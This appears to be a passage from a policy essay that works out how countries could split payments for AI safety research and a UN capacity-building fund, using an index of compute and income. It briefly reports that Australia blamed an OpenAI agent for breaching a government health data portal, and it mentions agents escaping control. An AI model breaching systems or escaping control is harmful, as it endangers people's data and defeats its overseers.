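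The two presidents met there on 19 November. Xi called for the countries to coordinate on safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Trump said the same day that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That commitment covers how armed forces use AI, and either country could keep it while doubling its compute every few months.

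The dialogue imposes no obligations on other states, but it also excludes them. VOA reports that Australia blamed an OpenAI agent for a breach of a government health data portal. A channel between the United States and China would not oblige either country to warn Australia about a similar breach.

American export controls already limit latecomers' compute. A November 2026 rule requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies based in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. On that account, a Malaysian cloud company could need a licence for chips that an American competitor could install in Malaysia without one. The rule does not limit how many chips American companies can run in the United States.

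Trump has also suggested that China could buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are now off limits, in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. That would limit when a latecomer could buy chips instead of how many it could buy. If the world's stock of compute kept growing 3.3-fold a year, a chip bought two years late would add only about an eleventh as much to China's share of the total as the same chip would today.

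## What a share would mean as payments for safety research and capacity building

Index shares divide money more easily than they divide compute. No country can end up with a negative payment, and no government has to guess how many chips it would have bought without an agreement. The rule is:

payment = index share × total bill

In the reference case, the United States would owe $465 million of a $1 billion budget. The rule does not specify how large the budget should be, what it should fund, or which kinds of spending count as payment.

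### Two bills

The first cost to share is a global fund the UN has proposed to help developing countries gain access to AI. Secretary-General António Guterres called for the fund at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, with a target of $3 billion (UN News, 2026). That target is the top of the range in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), which suggests an initial $1–3 billion to support countries over two to four years.

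The second bill is 0.1% of world income each year. With the populations and market-rate incomes used earlier, world income is about $110 trillion, so the bill is $110 billion. It would be $194 billion in purchasing-power dollars, but countries would have to pay into a fund in ordinary dollars.

The table applies the reference case to both bills and compares each payment with one year's national income at market rates.

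| | Index share, % | Payment to a $3 billion fund | % of national income | Payment to a $110 billion yearly budget | % of national income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 46.5 | $1.4 billion | 0.0048 | $51 billion | 0.175 |
| China | 14.3 | $428 million | 0.0023 | $15.7 billion | 0.084 |
| India | 1.55 | $47 million | 0.0012 | $1.7 billion | 0.044 |
| Low-income states | 0.005 | $135,000 | 0.00003 | $5 million | 0.001 |
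| World | 100 | $3 billion | 0.0027 | $110 billion | 0.1 |

A country would pay a percentage of its income equal to the world rate (total payments as a percentage of world income) multiplied by its index share and divided by its share of world income. The United States has 26.5% of world income at market rates and an index share of 46.5%, so it would pay at 1.75 times the world rate. China has 17% of world income and would pay at 0.84 times the world rate.

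The UN fund would cost each American about $4, paid once. The larger budget would cost about $150 per American and $11 per Chinese person every year. The American amount, at least, is large enough for voters to notice.

Both payments go abroad in dollars, which is a reason to use the mixed method, which converts capacity at market rates. Under that method, the American share rises to 52.3%, while China's falls to 12.1% and India's to 0.9%. The United States would then pay $1.57 billion of the $3 billion fund, China $362 million and India $27 million.

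The UN's own proposal asks governments and charities for voluntary contributions "based on their capacity to contribute", without considering responsibility. If governments covered the whole fund by capacity alone, the United States would pay $630 million and China $555 million. At the UN's regular budget rates, they would pay $660 million and $600 million. Adding compute to the formula more than doubles the American payment and reduces the Chinese one.

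At a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026, Guterres pointed to the large American share of the world's supercomputing power, according to *Global AI Governance Takes Center Stage*. He was raising a concern about concentrated power and did not propose using that share as a basis for contributions.

### What $3 billion would buy

The United Nations sorts countries into five tiers of AI capacity. Countries in the bottom tier typically have no national AI strategy or no clear plan for carrying one out. They also typically have unreliable electricity, little computing power and few trained people. In 2024, 59% of UN members and 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy. The fund would aim to give each bottom-tier country the minimum skills, compute, data and models it needs to run small projects of its own and take an informed part in negotiations.

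The UN counts 92 members as vulnerable because they are least developed, landlocked or small island states. If the fund divided $3 billion equally among them, each would get about $33 million. At $35,000 a chip, the price xAI paid for Colossus, each country could buy roughly 930 H100-equivalents, with nothing left for buildings, electricity or staff. The whole fund would buy about 86,000, or 0.4% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, so it would hardly change who owns the world's compute, though it could pay for a modest start in many countries.

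Governments needn't pay their whole share in cash from their budgets. One option in the UN proposal is for technology platforms to donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Raising $3 billion in a year would take between $6 trillion and $30 trillion of these transactions. The precedent is an airline ticket charge that has raised over $2.5 billion for the health agency Unitaid since 2006, which is less than the AI fund's target.

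Another option is to borrow against future contributions. Donors to the vaccine alliance Gavi sign binding pledges lasting 10 to 20 years, and the World Bank sells bonds against those pledges so that Gavi gets the money at once. An AI fund could do the same, which might suit countries that accept their share but can't pay it this year. But interest would add to the cost, and hardware bought with the money would be obsolete long before the donors finished paying for it.

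The proposal also includes debt relief, in which a creditor cancels a debt and the debtor spends an equivalent amount on AI. The creditor would want the full amount credited toward its share under the index. But if investors valued a $100 million debt at $40 million because they did not expect full repayment, the creditor gives up only $40 million by cancelling it. Crediting the full $100 million would let the creditor meet part of its share with $60 million it had already lost.

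### Public spending on safety research

Governments spend much less than $1 billion a year on AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. The British institute has had a budget of about £66 million (roughly $85 million) a year. The US Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024. Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years, or about US$7 million a year. India allotted around $2.5 million to the safety part of its five-year national AI programme. China's counterpart is a network of existing research institutes, and its spending is hard to separate from theirs.

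These rounded figures come from announcements in 2024 and 2025, and later budgets may differ. They add up to a little over $100 million a year. The true public total is higher because governments also pay for safety research through universities, science agencies and defence departments.

Estimates of charitable spending on AI safety in 2024 were also a little over $100 million. That suggests institutes and charities together spend about $200 million a year, but definitions of safety research vary so much that the total could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Company spending is even less certain, because developers don't report it in a consistent way.

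Institute budgets bear little relation to index shares. The United Kingdom has about 69 million people with an average income of around $60,000, which gives it about 2.8% of world capacity. If it also had 1% of the world's compute, it would owe about $19 million of a $1 billion safety budget, less than a quarter of what its institute already spends. The United States would owe more than 40 times the $10 million that Congress set aside for its institute. Part of the British institute's budget pays for tests of models that American companies built.

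### Company spending

American officials could reply that most safety research in the United States happens inside companies, and that this work should count towards the American share. The climate framework offers some support for this, since it counted a cut in emissions equally whether a government or a power company made it, because the effect on the atmosphere was the same.

A company can keep the results of its safety research to itself, and it has commercial reasons to do some of the work anyway. A developer that trains its chatbot to refuse requests for malware is partly finishing its own product. So if the index charges a country for the risk that its chips create, ordinary safety work by the chips' owners is a poor substitute for a contribution to the common budget.

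Suppose American companies spend $500 million a year on safety, with $400 million going to testing and correcting their own models and $100 million to methods that other developers can use. If all of this counted toward the United States' $465 million share, the government would owe the common budget nothing. If only the $100 million counted, it would owe $365 million. Even the $100 million credit is generous if the companies would have published the work anyway.

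Requiring publication would be too strict, though. A study of how to get a model to give useful advice on making a pathogen should stay confidential. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, note that the British institute has been setting up channels to exchange model evaluation information with foreign partners. A rule could count confidential research if the company gave the results to several countries' institutes and they confirmed that the research was useful.

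A levy avoids most of these disputes. If the US government collected its $465 million from the owners of the roughly 14.4 million H100-equivalents in the country at the end of 2025, the charge would be $32 a chip each year, or less than 0.1% of what xAI paid per chip. The companies could continue their own research, and no one would have to audit it.

### Research that protects a state's own firms

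The same problem arises when a government pays for the research. Suppose an American agency spends $100 million protecting domestic laboratories from hackers who want to steal their models. Other countries benefit if this keeps a dangerous model away from criminals. But it also helps American companies keep their lead, so the Chinese government would hardly regard it as a contribution to a common effort.

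One way to decide how much credit research should earn toward a state's share is to ask whether a rival state would want it to succeed. China has good reason to want American developers to prevent their AI agents from escaping control, since an escaped agent could attack Chinese networks as easily as American ones. China has much less reason to want those developers to protect trade secrets from Chinese companies. Research on control would then get full credit, and research on commercial security little or none.

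Many projects would fall in between, and governments would argue about each of them. A simpler rule would cap each country's credit for domestic research at half its payment. The United States could then claim up to $232.5 million for its own programmes and would pay the rest into the common budget. Half is an arbitrary figure, but a cap limits how much any government can gain by relabelling what it already does.

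### Money, training, chips and models

For capacity building, Dennis and colleagues distinguish between sharing the resources used to build AI, sharing access to finished systems and sharing the financial proceeds. The index can be used to price all three, but some are much easier to value than others.

A dollar has the same value whoever gives it, and the recipient may decide that it needs power lines more than AI tools. Only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023, so an internet cable may do more for AI there than a model would. But a donor could relabel money it was already giving for electricity or schools, so governments would need to agree on a base year and credit only the increase.

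Training costs little and spreads almost no dangerous capability, but the people trained may leave. Dennis and colleagues cite a finding that only about one-fifth of AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022. If a $10,000 course had the same result, each researcher who stayed would cost $50,000. Teaching civil servants is probably a safer investment, since their skills are less useful to AI laboratories abroad. The United Nations credits a German programme for officials with strong results, reporting that over 87% of its graduates put national AI strategies into practice within 18 months. However, the UN doesn't compare them with officials who didn't attend, and some of the graduates' governments may already have been preparing strategies.

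Donors can share computing time by giving away chips or paying for cloud services. Chips give the recipient more independence and are hard to take back, but they need a reliable power supply and lose value quickly. Cloud credits don't require the recipient to build anything, but the provider can cut off a user who breaks the rules, or a whole country in a political dispute.

Under the location rule, donated chips would also increase what the recipient owes, while cloud credits would not. The index should therefore count donated chips as the donor's.

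Access to models is the hardest transfer to value. At the start of 2025, people in most countries could already use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, so a donor that offered free accounts might be paying for something the market was about to provide. A health ministry or a small software company would gain more from discounts on high-volume use.

Developers can also release a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, for anyone to download. The Chinese company Moonshot AI planned to do this in July 2026 with Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, according to AI Central's *China Plants The Flag*. At half a byte per parameter, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes. Although the download is free, holding the weights in memory to run the model would take 18 H100 chips, which would cost $630,000 at the price xAI paid per chip. A state could get credit for paying for those chips,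 but it should get none for a release that a company made for its own reasons.

### What the UN and China have offered

The UN has so far mostly provided forums rather than money. In July 2026 it held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva and launched a commission to widen access to AI. The commission's more than 40 members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and ZTE. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that civil society groups objected to being left out. The commission has a practical mandate and no power to regulate.

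Regional plans are also at an early stage. In October 2026, eight months after the launch of its joint "AI 10 Billion Initiative" with the African Development Bank, UNDP (2026) described a visit to the bank as a step towards delivery. A separate African plan announced a $60 billion fund in 2025. The United Nations warns that several such announcements don't identify the source of the money. It also warns that 48 vulnerable states outside Africa might still get nothing even if the African fund covered the whole continent.

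China has made specific promises, mostly in kind. In his speech *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years, cooperation centres with six groups of states, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. The day before the speech, 29 countries, ten of them African and none Western, founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai.

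Xi did not say how much the package would cost. If each training place cost $10,000, all 5,000 would cost $50 million, or about an eighth of China's $428 million share of the UN fund. The places alone would cover that share only if each were worth $85,500, a plausible value for a master's degree but not for a short seminar. The centres and the weather system could be worth more than the training, but outsiders can't tell without knowing what these projects cost and how much China would have spent anyway.

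The promises also serve Chinese interests. Financial Express' *What is WAICO?* reports that analysts interviewed by Reuters think China is building a coalition around cheaper models and access to technology, to compete with an order that depends on American chips and cloud services. A weather warning is just as useful to a farmer in Ethiopia whatever China's motive, but the motive may influence which countries get one.

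### What the United States has refused

The United States was more willing to contribute in 2024, when it promised $100 million under a partnership for wider access to AI. That was about 7% of what it would owe the $3 billion fund. In 2025 it refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. In February 2026 it was one of only two countries to vote against the UN's scientific panel on AI, according to Global Times' *Why the US shows little interest in global AI governance* (2026), a hostile commentary in Chinese state media.

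Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the New Delhi summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. But The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance* reported that he also said "America wants to help" and recommended that countries buy the best available technology instead of waiting to build everything themselves. In June, the State Department official Jacob Helberg made a similar case to members of Pax Silica, an American-led group for technology supply chains. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that he urged governments to pursue "innovation sovereignty", meaning the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs.

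Kratsios repeated the refusal at the UN Security Council in September, telling other governments to legislate for their own people. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had urged international cooperation at the same meeting, according to *US ‘totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence’* (News, 2026).

An export sold at the market price isn't a payment towards a shared cost, even when it builds capacity. If an American company sells a $100 million data centre to Kenya for $80 million and the US government covers the difference, the United States should be credited with $20 million. For subsidised loans, only the value of the subsidy should count.

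These refusals make the American share of a UN fund largely hypothetical for now. If the other states covered the whole $3 billion, China's payment would rise from $428 million to about $800 million. Global Times proposes that the United States and China jointly support capacity building in poorer states, which would at least not require the United States to accept a bill from the UN.

### Whether offers are better than obligations

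Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, argue that benefit sharing has become a form of soft power between the United States and China, and that it may deepen poor countries' dependence on them. They compare it with global health, where countries that provided genetic samples for research have often gone without the resulting vaccines and medicines. They hope that large markets such as India can bargain for better terms. India already deals with both sides. It joined Pax Silica in February 2026 and belongs to BRICS, one of six groups to which China has promised a cooperation centre.

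A formula would reduce donors' influence over recipients. If China owes $428 million to a fund because of its income and compute, it can't easily withdraw the money when a recipient votes against it. If donors and recipients ran the fund jointly, a poor state also wouldn't have to choose a patron. But these advantages depend on donors paying in cash. If China can pay with Huawei chips and the United States with credits for American cloud services, each will prefer recipients that it hopes to keep as customers.

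Under a formula, donors may give less if they get no influence in return. States with little to offer either power would probably accept that drawback more readily than India would.

### China as payer and recipient

China's place in such a fund depends on whether the rules use national averages, individual incomes or AI capacity. Dennis and colleagues define low- and middle-income countries by the World Bank's limit of $14,005 a year in 2023. China's average income was about $13,300 at market rates in 2024, which suggests that it is still below that limit and could in principle receive payments. But in the UN's tiers it clearly belongs at the top, among the countries that develop their own foundation models.

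In the income model behind the index, about 259 million people in China are below the $12,000 threshold, out of 3.9 billion worldwide. If a $3 billion fund spent the same amount on each person below the threshold, China would pay $428 million and receive $199 million, for a net payment of $229 million. India would pay $47 million and receive $721 million. The low-income states would receive about $489 million.

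It would make little sense for China to send money to Geneva and get nearly half of it back. The UN fund wouldn't return that much anyway, because it gives priority to the least prepared countries. The Chinese government could use its own taxes to help its poorer residents. China should therefore be a payer as far as money is concerned.

China could still receive help that is hard to buy, such as foreign methods for testing and controlling advanced models. Its developers and regulators would benefit from these methods, just as American ones would benefit from Chinese methods. Exchanging this knowledge is worthwhile whether China counts as rich or poor, because a failure in either country could affect both.

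### Which principle supports which payment

The earlier calculation of a weight from a budget matched safety research to the responsibility half of the index and capacity building to the capacity half. Responsibility for a data centre in Texas doesn't explain why its owner should pay for computer courses in Malawi. A duty of rich people to help poor ones could explain it, and that duty would exist even if the United States had no chips.

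Suppose governments agreed on a $1 billion safety budget and the $3 billion UN fund. The table splits the safety budget according to compute and the fund according to capacity, and compares the result with that of using equal weights for both. Figures are in millions of dollars.

| | Safety, by compute | Capacity building, by capacity | Total | Total at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 720 | 630 | 1,350 | 1,860 |
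| China | 100 | 555 | 655 | 570 |
| India | 10 | 63 | 73 | 62 |

Because three-quarters of this money is for aid, matching each payment to its purpose lowers the American total by $510 million and raises the Chinese and Indian totals. A package with more safety research would do the opposite. China therefore has a financial reason to prefer safety spending to aid when other countries are also paying, although it has publicly offered mostly aid.

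Some spending fits both principles. A Kenyan team that learns to test foreign models for errors in Swahili helps Kenyan users and may also find a fault that the developer missed. Dividing the cost of such projects using equal weights seems as reasonable as using any others.

### Compensation for latecomers

Neither capacity nor responsibility justifies compensating countries that agree not to develop advanced AI. Suppose a treaty stops an Indonesian company from training a model that would have earned it $200 million. Indonesia's loss doesn't depend on how much compute the United States has or how rich Americans are. The case for compensation is closer to the case for paying a landowner whose field the state floods to build a dam. Even a rich landowner should be paid, because he gives something up for everyone else's benefit.

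The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would protect the leaders' existing advantage, so they should pay at least part of the compensation. A sceptic would compare the treaty with a ban on dumping waste in a river, for which a factory gets no compensation because it never had a right to dump. If training such a model endangers other people, the sceptic would say, the Indonesian company has no better claim than the factory. That would be convincing if the rule had applied to everyone from the beginning, but the leaders would already have their advantage when it took effect.

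Countries that can't buy chips because of American export controls have a weaker claim. Refusing to sell chips to a country is different from making it promise never to have them. The World Internet Conference argues that technology controls make states less able and less willing to take part in joint governance. That may be a practical reason to relax the controls, but it doesn't show that the United States owes those countries money.

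Compensation could be access instead of cash. Dennis and colleagues describe a bargain in which countries that accept safety rules get a share of AI's benefits, and cite President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme, which offered civilian nuclear technology. They note that a state that trusts such a promise might do better by investing less in its own AI and relying on the shared benefits.

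A country that gave up its own AI programme in return for access to US models could end up with neither. On 12 June 2026, for example, the US government applied export controls to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to Financial Express. Cash paid in advance into an independent account would be more dependable, although the country's loss from giving up its programme would still be hard to measure because nobody can observe profits from a model that was never trained.

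### Whether sharing compute spreads the risk

The most serious objection to capacity building is that it could give more people the means to cause harm. Atoms for Peace is a model for capacity building, but it also illustrates this risk. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Dennis and colleagues also point to theoretical work in which sharing technology intensifies a race, because a state that was too far behind to compete now thinks it can win.

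This is unlikely for the poorest countries because the amounts of compute are too small. At the rate assumed earlier, 930 H100-equivalents would take about 17 years to repeat Grok 4's training. They could reach 10²⁴ operations, the limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, in 12 days, so inspectors enforcing that treaty would have to monitor them. But they would still be only 0.005% of the world's stock of compute.

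If the fund instead pooled all $3 billion in one shared facility, like the physics laboratory CERN, the facility's 86,000 chips could in theory train a model as large as Grok 4 in about ten weeks. Researchers from many poor countries could do work there that they couldn't do at a small national centre. One large site is also much easier to inspect than 92 small ones, so pooling might be safer if the members agreed on what to run.

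Misuse of existing models is a more realistic danger than a new frontier model. A national centre with 930 chips could run about 50 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3, and a criminal with access could use some of them to write malware. But he could also rent chips from a cloud company, which may be more convenient than using a university that checks its users. The added risk depends mainly on who gets access and how closely the operator supervises them.

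The objection is much stronger when the recipient is already close to the frontier. Selling China a million advanced chips could affect a race in a way that giving Malawi 930 of them could not. The risk is therefore a good reason to exclude countries with strong AI industries from compute transfers, but not to refuse small transfers to other countries.

Donors could avoid most of the risk by giving applications and training instead. A village can use flood warnings even if its government owns no chips. People trained to test models or report incidents can make AI safer for others too. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with basic digital infrastructure and applications for development, which they regard as promising and low-risk.

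The United Nations warns that countries without their own AI capacity risk becoming mere consumers of technology designed elsewhere, and a transfer of only finished applications would leave them in that position. A ministry that can't run or modify its flood-warning model has to trust the foreign supplier to maintain it. For the poorest states, a sensible package would probably begin with applications, connections and training, and add a small amount of compute once local people had a use for it. A cluster of 930 chips needs about a megawatt of steady power, and many of the places the fund is meant to help don't yet have that to spare.
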